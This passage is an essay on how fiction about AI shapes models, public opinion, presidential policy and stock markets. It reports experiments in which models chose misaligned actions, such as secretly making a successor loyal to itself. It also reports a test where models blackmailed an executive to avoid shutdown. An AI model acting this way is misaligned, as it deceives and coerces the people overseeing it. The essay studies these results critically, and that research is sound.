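The invented documents took many forms, including research papers, news articles, textbook chapters, passages of science fiction and plot summaries of films.

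The researchers then asked each model 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering two actions, one of them misaligned but tempting. They based one question on a passage in the AI 2027 scenario in which an AI plans to make its successor loyal to itself. The model had to choose whether to design its successor to follow the developers' goals or secretly to follow the model's own. The invented documents dealt with situations similar to those in about two-thirds of the questions. The other questions came from textbooks and had no matching documents, so the researchers could use them to test whether the effect carries over.

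| Text used in pretraining | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| More text about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| More text about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Good examples of AI behavior had a far larger effect than bad ones. Extra text about misbehaving AI raised the rate of misbehavior by six points on the questions it matched and not at all on the others. Text about well-behaved AI also worked much better than no text about AI. Many of those documents show an AI that considers a harmful action and rejects it, while the model trained without any text about AI had few examples of such a choice in its training text.

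Post-training weakened the benefit of good examples but didn't remove it. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model given good examples. The gap had shrunk from 36 points to 25. Post-training did remove the harm from bad examples spread throughout pretraining. The model given those examples then did better than the ordinary one, perhaps because it is easier to train a model out of behaviour it has already learned to recognise. Bad examples that came only late in pretraining left a lasting increase in misaligned actions.

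Random guessing would score 50% on questions with two options, so the ordinary model's 45% is close to chance. The fall to 9% is much too large to be an accident. But it only shows which answer a small model picks in a one-question test, and a capable model with access to somebody's files might behave differently. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of fiction, because the researchers removed news reports and technical papers about AI along with stories about HAL.

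### Blackmail in a test

In 2025 Anthropic published an experiment that tested its own and other companies' models in a scenario resembling fiction. An AI running an invented firm's email system learns that an executive is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 96% of the runs, and models from Google, OpenAI and xAI did so in 80% or more. Anthropic said it had not seen such behaviour outside tests.

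In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that the main problem was a gap in Claude's safety training, rather than Anthropic accidentally rewarding such conduct. Nearly all of that training had consisted of ordinary chats, in which Claude could only reply and couldn't take actions such as sending an email. In a situation that this training didn't cover, the model fell back on what its pretraining text suggested an AI would do next. In their account, it treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story. It behaved even worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

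They thought the model had "most likely" learned these expectations from science fiction. To change them, they had a language model write stories in which an AI acts according to Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of the values it wants Claude to have. The stories weren't about blackmail. Many described ordinary difficult conversations in which the AI stays calm or sets a limit. Training on these stories together with documents about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Adding about 12,000 stories to the documents reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3 compared with the documents alone.

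This is good evidence that stories can improve a model's behaviour in tests it wasn't trained on. It is much weaker evidence that stories caused the original behaviour, because a treatment can work without reversing the cause. Kutasov and colleagues also found a treatment that used no fiction. They trained Claude on conversations in which it advises people who face ethical dilemmas, and average misbehaviour in three tests of this kind fell from 22% to about 1%. Showing that science fiction caused the blackmail would require removing it from the training text, leaving in the essays and news reports about dangerous AI, and checking whether the blackmail stopped. The closest experiment is by Tice and colleagues, who removed nearly all text about AI from a small model's training data. The model still chose the misaligned action 31% of the time.

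The headlines left out much of this. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) presents the stories as the cause. The article quotes Anthropic as blaming "internet text that portrays AI as evil", which would include forum posts and worried essays as well as novels, and later adds that this explanation may be incomplete. The headline omits the gap in safety training, which was Anthropic's main finding and the part the company could fix directly.

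If science fiction is partly responsible, its influence bypasses authors' intentions in a way that Stross didn't mention. An engineer who copies a dystopia has to misread it or ignore its message, but a model in pretraining learns to continue a warning about a treacherous computer just as it learns to continue a recipe, and the author's disapproval is only more text to predict. Writers who want to be careful can still write about AI. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, examples of an AI that is tempted and refuses worked better than no examples of AI at all.

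### What influence does to the scores

Influence can make a genre look prophetic when nobody in it has any foresight. Take again the 1,500 claims with a 4% chance each, of which luck alone would make about 60 come true, and rarely more than 75. Now suppose that 100 of those claims are favourites of people who can afford to build things, and that their enthusiasm raises the chance for those claims to 20%. The expected total becomes

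1,400 × 0.04 + 100 × 0.20 = 76

A grader would conclude that the writers had beaten chance, although every one of them had guessed.

The same influence is useful for forecasting. If wealthy founders love a story, that is a reason to expect its devices on the market, whether or not the writer knew anything about the future. In the case of *Minority Report*, it would have been a reason to expect products with gesture control, but not widespread use of them in offices.

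The flag for self-fulfilling claims also covers models trained on the story, which is why it appears beside HAL. These claims, like Orwell's, are checked against the world of 2026, except the one about *Minority Report*, which is set in 2054.

| Work | Claim | Kind | Grade | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Star Trek* | People talk to a computer from any room, and it answers | Form | Hit | Self-fulfilling |
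| *Minority Report* (film) | Professionals sort data by gesturing at a wall of images | Form | Not yet due | |
| *2001: A Space Odyssey* | An AI harms people to avoid being switched off | Capability | Partial hit | Self-fulfilling |
| *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* | A cheap guide full of errors replaces a more reliable one | Social response | Partial hit | |

HAL counts as a partial hit because the blackmail happened only in tests, and its flag is tentative for the same reasons as Anthropic's explanation. The *Star Trek* claim is the only full hit in the table, but it is weak evidence of foresight because two of the companies that made it come true were trying to do so. Adams's forecast came only partly true, but it deserves more credit because no company set out to copy the Guide's mistakes, although xAI did copy its jokes.

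## How fiction shapes what the public, governments and investors expect

Fiction can affect the uptake of AI without influencing engineers if it shapes what the public, governments and investors expect. Few *Star Trek* fans can build a talking speaker, but many more can vote, refuse a product or sell shares, and officials write rules for machines that they may know mostly from films.

### Surveys from before ChatGPT

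For *Scary Robots* (2019), Cave, Dihal and Kate Coughlan of the BBC turned the four hopes and four fears into eight claims and put them to an online panel of 1,078 people in Britain. Respondents said which claims they had heard before, then scored each from 1 to 10 for how likely they thought it was and how they felt about it. The table counts scores of 8 to 10 as "likely" or "excited" and scores of 1 to 3 as "concerned".

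| AI might... | Heard it before | Likely | Excited | Concerned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| do more everyday tasks for us (ease) | 53% | 48% | 29% | 13% |
| let us live forever (immortality) | 19% | 19% | 25% | 21% |
| become the perfect friend (gratification) | 16% | 18% | 11% | 30% |
| strengthen our military (dominance) | 30% | 42% | 17% | 34% |
| replace the need for humans (obsolescence) | 55% | 35% | 8% | 51% |
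| be better company than people (alienation) | 20% | 18% | 8% | 51% |
| make computers more powerful than us (uprising) | 44% | 30% | 7% | 45% |
| make us more machine than human (inhumanity) | 13% | 12% | 8% | 38% |

Only ease and immortality excited more people than they worried. Far more people had heard the claim that computers might become more powerful than us than the claim that AI might become a friend, and more thought it likely. Yet AI friendship arrived first, at least for the roughly 8% of American adults online who now consider a chatbot a friend. The uprising claim is also mildly worded. Somebody can expect computers to become more powerful than people without expecting them to revolt, so the 30% doesn't measure belief in a revolt like the one in *The Terminator*.

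The survey also included a question about how people would describe AI to a friend. Of the 622 who answered, 42% gave a plausible description and 25% mentioned robots. Only 14 people, about 2%, mentioned fiction, and every title they named was a film or television series. The answers show that many people associated AI with robots, but not that films were the reason. People may have forgotten where the association came from, or picked it up from the Terminator pictures that newspapers print beside articles about AI.

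In July 2019, Kelley, Yang and colleagues asked 10,005 people in Australia, Brazil, Canada, France, India, Nigeria, South Korea and the United States where they learned about AI. Their paper, *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2021), also cites an earlier finding that 58% of people get information about AI from "movies, TV, and social media". That figure comes from *Survey Shows Wide Gap in Consumer Sentiment on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a press release from the venture capital firm Blumberg Capital about a survey of 1,000 American consumers. The press release says movies, television *or* social media, so the 58% would include people who had only watched a news report or read a friend's post. It is almost no evidence of how many people learn about AI from fiction.

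In Kelley and colleagues' survey, 40% of respondents had learned something about AI from films or TV shows, slightly fewer than from social media (45%) or television reports (42%). Only 13% had learned from using a product with AI in it.

Both surveys predate ChatGPT by more than three years. About half of American adults now say they use a chatbot, but the public remains uneasy about AI. In AP-NORC's poll *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), 64% held that view and 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026) found more negative than positive views in all five surveys it compared. It also reports a September poll by Quinnipiac University in which 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

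The 73% can't be compared with the 45% of British people who were concerned about more powerful computers, because the countries, questions and scales all differ. It also isn't good evidence for the influence of films. Human extinction is a film plot, but in 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public statement that AI posed a risk of extinction, so a worried American could have got the idea from them.

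### Do frightening films make people afraid?

Several surveys, including the University of Delaware's *New survey finds science fiction one of many factors* (2020), have found a correlation between people's exposure to science fiction and their attitudes to AI. Films about killer machines may make people distrust AI, but people who already distrust technology may choose those films. Following technology news could also lead someone both to watch them and to fear AI. An experiment can separate these explanations.

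The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter published a study in 2018 on autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision, and summarised it for Good Authority. They surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans and tested whether using the campaigners' phrase "killer robots" in the question affected people's responses. They also asked everyone which of a list of popular films and series they had seen. Half the sample answered this before the question about weapons, so they had science fiction in mind when they gave their opinion, and the other half answered it afterwards.

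Neither change made a significant difference across the sample. Only the most devoted science fiction fans were more opposed to the weapons, and their opposition was stronger if the list of films came first. The result for fans is weaker evidence than the overall one, because an effect in one subgroup can easily arise by chance and the experiment did not control how much science fiction people had watched.

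The experiment is also limited because participants read a list of titles rather than watching a film, and most Americans had known about the Terminator for decades before Young and Carpenter questioned them. The result shows that a reminder changes little, but it can't show what opinion would be in a country that had never seen such films.

Other researchers have tested the effects of actual stories. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) reports three experiments on dystopian fiction, in which some participants read and watched parts of *The Hunger Games*, a story about teenagers fighting a cruel government. Dystopian stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, including violence, but didn't reduce their trust in politics, the effect critics usually expect. In a 2015 field experiment by the psychologists Martina Mara and Markus Appel, people who read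 a short science fiction story before meeting an android found it less eerie than others did. So stories can shift attitudes, at least briefly, but not always towards fear.

Vicsek and Pinter (2026), in *Envisioning AI futures*, looked for a subtler influence. They interviewed 60 students in Budapest who were not studying science or technology, half in 2021–22 and half in 2024–25. They asked each student to imagine a very bad and a very good future with AI, however unlikely, and asked separately what they expected to happen.

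The students described bad futures easily, often drawing on films. One student, asked for a distant negative future, said only that it would be like *The Matrix*. Their good futures were either short and vague or close to the present, with robots that wash the dishes and houses that obey spoken commands. Without prompting, 50 of the 60 students brought up science fiction. One student felt influenced by *The Terminator* without having seen it. Eight said science fiction hadn't influenced them, though seven of those eight had also brought it up.

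Most of these students thought the films held some truth but greatly exaggerated it, and that anything like them was 100 to 200 years away. Vicsek and Pinter conclude that science fiction affects what people can imagine more than what they expect. Students interviewed after ChatGPT's release relied less on films and more on their own use of AI, and talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair automated decisions.

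Sixty students in one city can't represent the public, and interviews can't prove where an idea came from. But the distinction between how people picture AI and what they think about policy explains why Young and Carpenter, who measured opinions, found so little. A film can give someone a mental picture of AI without deciding their view of a treaty.

### Two presidents and two films

On 4 June 1983, Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David. In the film, a teenager looking for new computer games dials into the military computer that controls America's nuclear missiles and starts what he thinks is a game, and the computer nearly launches a real war. In *Dark Territory* (2016), the journalist Fred Kaplan describes how Reagan told the plot to his advisers and members of Congress a few days later. He asked General John Vessey, the country's most senior military officer, whether this could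 really happen. Vessey returned a week later and said the problem was much worse than the president thought. In September 1984, Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145, which set a policy for protecting government computers and gave the National Security Agency a leading role.

The first half of this story is well supported. In his 1991 biography of Reagan, Lou Cannon also describes him telling members of Congress about the film. The evidence that the film led to the directive is weaker, because the directive came 15 months later and there were other reasons to act. The directive replaced a 1977 policy on government telecommunications, and in August 1983 the press reported that young hackers from Milwaukee had broken into dozens of computers, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory. The film probably made senior officials look at the problem sooner, but some directive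 might well have followed without it.

There is better evidence for the film's influence on Congress. A House committee's 1984 report on the first federal law against computer crime cited *WarGames* as a realistic picture of how a home computer could dial into others. The citation was justified, because the film's writers had consulted Willis Ware, a RAND computer scientist who had warned of the same weakness in 1967. The film brought his neglected warning to legislators, who acted on the risk of break-ins and ignored the intelligent machine, which the writers had made up.

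In 2023, Joe Biden watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David. Its villain is the Entity, an AI that has escaped human control and, in the opening scenes, tricks a submarine's crew into destroying their own vessel. On 30 October, Biden signed an executive order on AI. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, who had watched the film with him, told the Associated Press that if Biden hadn't already been worried about AI, he "saw plenty more to worry about" after it.

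Reed was there and spoke within months, so there is little reason to doubt that Biden saw the film and found it alarming. But Reed didn't claim the film led to the order, and the dates suggest it didn't. Biden had dropped in on a meeting with the heads of AI companies in May. The film opened on 12 July, and nine days later the White House announced safety promises from seven companies and said an executive order was on the way. The order made developers of the most powerful models report their safety tests to the government, and dealt with discrimination, privacy and the labelling of AI-made content, none of which appears in the film. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

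The selection effect applies to presidents too. Reagan saw hundreds of films at Camp David, and people don't tell stories about the ones that led to no directive. *WarGames* is the stronger of the two cases because officials learned something true from it that they hadn't known, whereas Biden's staff had already been working on AI for months.

### A memo from June 2028

Fiction about AI may also have moved share prices. On Sunday 22 February 2026, the investment research firm Citrini Research published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* on Substack. James van Geelen, the firm's founder, wrote it after discussions with Alap Shah, an investor. It is written as a memo to clients, dated 30 June 2028, that looks back on an economic collapse. The preface calls it "a scenario, not a prediction" and denies that it is "AI doomer fan-fiction".

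The memo's story runs as follows:

1. In late 2025, AI becomes good enough at programming for companies to consider building their own software instead of renting it. Software firms have to cut prices.
2. Companies of all kinds lay off office workers and spend part of the savings on more AI, which allows further layoffs.
3. AI agents start shopping for people. They compare every price and avoid card fees, which ruins businesses that rely on customers' habits, such as DoorDash, a food delivery app, and American Express.
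4. Former office workers spend less and take jobs as drivers, which lowers pay there too. Output keeps growing, but the money doesn't reach consumers. The memo calls this "Ghost GDP".
5. Software companies default on their loans, markets crash in November 2027, and lenders begin to doubt whether even well-off borrowers can repay their mortgages.
6. By June 2028, unemployment is 10.2% and the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, has fallen 38% from its peak in October 2026.

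The post that launched the essay got 19 million views in a day, according to Axios' *The AI doom-and-gloom scenario captivating Wall Street* (2026). Shares in several companies it named fell sharply on Monday.

| Share or index | Fall on 23 February | What reporters linked it to |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 13% | Anthropic's news about programming with Claude Code |
| CrowdStrike | 9.8% | A new Anthropic tool that finds security flaws |
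| KKR | 8.9% | The memo |
| American Express | 7.2% | The memo |
| DoorDash | 6.6% | The memo |
| Mastercard | nearly 6% | The memo |
| S&P 500 | 1% | New tariffs and worries about AI |

The figures for American Express, DoorDash and the private equity firm KKR come from a CNN report that the blog Observational Epidemiology (2026) quotes. Wealth Professional's *Stocks discover there is no “Liberation Day” from tariffs or AI risk* gives the figures for IBM and Mastercard and reports that traders were citing the memo that day.

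### How much of the fall the memo caused

Tariffs were the other big news. On Friday the Supreme Court had struck down many of President Trump's import taxes. He announced a new 10% tariff the same day and raised it to 15% on Saturday. Choe's full report on Monday's trading for the Associated Press, *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs* (2026), attributes the fall to tariffs and fear of AI competition and does not mention Citrini.

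The timing doesn't show whether the tariffs or the memo caused the fall, because investors knew about both before trading opened. Early on Monday, prices were falling in Asia and Europe and S&P 500 futures were down 0.22%, Edwards (2026) reported in *Stocks sell off as traders wake up*. The index then opened almost flat and briefly rose before software and financial shares dropped, according to Sosnick (2026), a strategist at Interactive Brokers. That pattern fits the memo better than the tariffs, but only loosely.

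The size of the individual falls is better evidence. DoorDash delivers meals from nearby restaurants, so a tax on imports doesn't obviously explain why its shares fell more than six times as far as the index. If the market as a whole explains one percentage point of each fall, about 5.6 points remain for DoorDash and 6.2 for American Express. These are upper limits on the memo's effect, because investors had already spent weeks selling shares in companies that AI might harm, and IBM and CrowdStrike fell even further on other AI news. CNN also chose which companies to list, and may have left out some that the memo named but whose shares barely moved.

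Bloomberg Law's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) seems about right in suggesting that, perhaps for the first time, a self-published online story helped to bring the market down. A commentator quoted in Fortune (2026) thought that the market was expensive and investors were looking for an excuse to sell. Van Geelen also told Bloomberg that investors were already anxious. He said he hadn't expected prices to move and wouldn't have given the essay away if he had (Oninvest).

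The economist Paul Krugman compared it with Orson Welles's 1938 radio version of *The War of the Worlds*, which frightened listeners who were already nervous about war (Krugman, in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*). Media historians such as Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow have argued that few listeners panicked in 1938 and that newspapers exaggerated the story. Krugman didn't intend this parallel, but the idea that fiction causes panic made an appealing headline in 2026 too.

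Without adding any new facts, the memo described a sequence of events in which each step made the next easier to imagine, as the invasion of Poland did in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment. It also attached companies' names to the steps. A story in which American Express does worst of the card companies gives investors a specific stock to sell, which a general worry about AI does not.

### The argument over the memo's economics

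Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, published a rebuttal within days, which Lichtenberg (2026) describes in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*. The rebuttal's author, Frank Flight, pointed out that economists struggle to forecast employment two months ahead. He also cited evidence that advertised jobs for software engineers were up 11% from a year earlier and that daily use of generative AI at work was stable. The rebuttal was a fair answer to anyone who thought the collapse had begun, but it was weak against the memo, which places most of the damage in 2027.

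Flight's more important argument is that AI may improve itself quickly, but companies adopt new technology slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again. Replacing office workers would also take far more computing power than companies use now. If that demand made computing more expensive than people for some tasks, companies would keep the people. That would slow the memo's loop, although less so if computing became cheaper.

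The deepest disagreement is about what happens to the money workers lose. The memo describes a company that used to spend $100 million a year on staff and $5 million on AI, and now spends $70 million and $20 million. Its workers lose $30 million a year. Of that, $15 million goes to AI suppliers, and the other $15 million becomes profit or lower prices. Demand collapses only if the people who receive the $30 million hardly spend it. Flight thinks this is absurd, because profits get reinvested, taxed or spent, and lower prices leave customers with more to spend on other things.

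Krugman agrees, but allows one exception. If the people and firms who lose out are deep in debt, they might cut their spending by more than the winners increase theirs. He sees no evidence of such debts. The memo does propose some, in mortgages and in loans to software companies, so it is less naive than its critics suggest. History offers a milder version of its story, in which workers suffered but there was no sudden collapse. In early industrial Britain, wages stagnated for decades while output per person rose, a period economists call Engels' pause.

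It is too early to test the memo's main claims. American unemployment was 4.1% in July 2026 (Kinahan (2026), in *Jobs Report and Drop in Unemployment Boost Markets*) and 4.0% in November. These figures don't refute the memo, because its scenario also has a calm headline rate in late 2026. Citrini never bet on the disaster it described. Van Geelen said his firm's model portfolio wasn't built for a crisis, and by November the firm had written that stocks were no longer cheap and the mood no longer bleak (Citrini (2026), in *State of the Themes*).

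The memo's forecast was self-fulfilling only in part. In the memo, Mastercard's shares fall 9% in a day in spring 2027, after AI agents have begun to avoid card fees. The memo's readers drove the real shares down nearly 6% the day after publication, although AI agents had not begun to avoid the fees. A lasting fall could have made more of the forecast come true, since boards in the memo cut staff because their share prices are down, but there is no evidence that any company did so because of the memo.

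### What the vivid futures crowd out

Fiction pushes expectations towards robots, revolt and sudden collapse. A quarter of the British descriptions of AI mention robots, and the worst futures the Hungarian students imagined include a revolt. The Citrini memo describes a sudden collapse without robots or a revolt.

The evidence that these pictures crowd out more ordinary worries is weaker than critics of science fiction assume. In Kelley and colleagues' 2019 survey, 52% of people expected AI to reduce their privacy, 53% expected it to destroy more jobs than it created, and 46% expected it to weaken personal relationships. People who had seen plenty of robot films still expected the problems that later arose. In Young and Carpenter's survey, too, few people gave science fiction as a reason for opposing autonomous weapons, and most gave moral or military reasons.

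The crowding out happens later, when people have to describe a worry and demand action on it. Vicsek and Pinter's students could tell a full story about a machine dictatorship but had nothing comparable for a biased hiring program. They also placed the dictatorship a century or more away, too far off to call for action now. People can even dismiss a real problem because it resembles a film, as when supporters of autonomous weapons accuse their opponents of scaremongering with pop culture.

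Who controls AI is another neglected issue. In *Scary Robots*, 62% of respondents didn't think they could influence how AI develops, and many blamed companies, politicians or experts who never ask them. None of the eight claims they had just judged was about who controls AI.

Stories of sudden collapse have a similar effect on the debate about work. A government preparing for the memo's crisis would watch the unemployment rate and the stock market. But the clearest sign of harm so far is in the hiring of people aged 22 to 25, which neither figure measures.
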